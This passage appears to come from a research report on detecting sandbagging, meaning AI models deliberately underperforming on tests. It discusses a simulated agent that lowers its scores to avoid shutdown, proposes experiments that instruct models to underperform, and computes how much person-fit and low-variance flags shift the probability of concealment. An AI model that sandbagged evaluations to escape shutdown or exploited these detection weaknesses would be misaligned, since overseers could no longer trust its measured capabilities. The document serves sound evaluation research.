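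*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* uses a sequence of scores to detect deliberate underperformance, but its detection method has not been tried on language models. Its simulated agent takes up to 50 tests in a row and is shut down if its total danger score reaches a limit. The method compares how probable the scores are for an agent that plans around this limit and for one that is incapable. It separated the two almost perfectly when the limit was lenient, but was almost useless when the limit was strictest and the period of freedom after the tests was long enough. The method also requires the agent to have its running total, which is not available to a language model if each item arrives in a separate request.

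Existing methods would be enough to measure a detection rate. Researchers could run several models ten or more times at an ordinary temperature, with and without an instruction to underperform, and publish the result for every item. They should use several versions of the instruction, since some make a model fail the same items in every run and others make it fail at random. They would also need to test weaker models that get similar scores without deliberately underperforming, because a lower score changes the variance by itself.

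### What a flag is worth when concealment is rare

As with fabricated data, most flags are false alarms if concealment is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models conceal something. A test with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate flags nine of them, along with 99 of the 990 others. Only nine of the 108 flagged models are concealing something, so a flag raises the probability of concealment from 1% to about 8%.

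The general rule uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

odds after a flag = odds before × detection rate / false-positive rate

The table applies this to the person-fit results and to the lower-tail test with ten runs. The last row assumes that every concealing model has half the variance expected under the null, and there is no evidence for that assumption.

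| Test | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Probability after a flag, if 1% before | If 10% before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-fit, targeted caution | 90% | 10% | 8% | 50% |
| Person-fit, uniform caution | 35% | 10% | 3% | 28% |
| Low variance over ten runs | 33% | 5% | 6% | 42% |

Nobody knows how common concealment is, so the starting probability has to come from other evidence, such as a model's reasoning or its behaviour outside tests. An auditor with good reason to suspect a particular model can start well above 1%, and the same flag then implies a much higher probability of concealment.

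A second flag helps only if the two tests make errors for different reasons. If two independent tests, each with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate, both flagged a model, the probability of deliberate underperformance would rise from 1% to 45%. But if an honest model has an unusual pattern of strengths, a second person-fit test on similar items will probably flag it again.

For low variance, the least reliable number in the table is probably the 5% false-positive rate, which holds only if the null model is right. If ordinary causes such as caches and averaging made the test flag 20% of honest models, a flag would raise the probability of concealment from 1% to 1.6%. A badly chosen null can produce even more false positives. With ten runs, the binomial null flags the honest model in the 200-item example 78% of the time. If it flagged all honest models at that rate, a flag would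 raise the probability from 1% to 1.3%, even if the test caught every concealing model.
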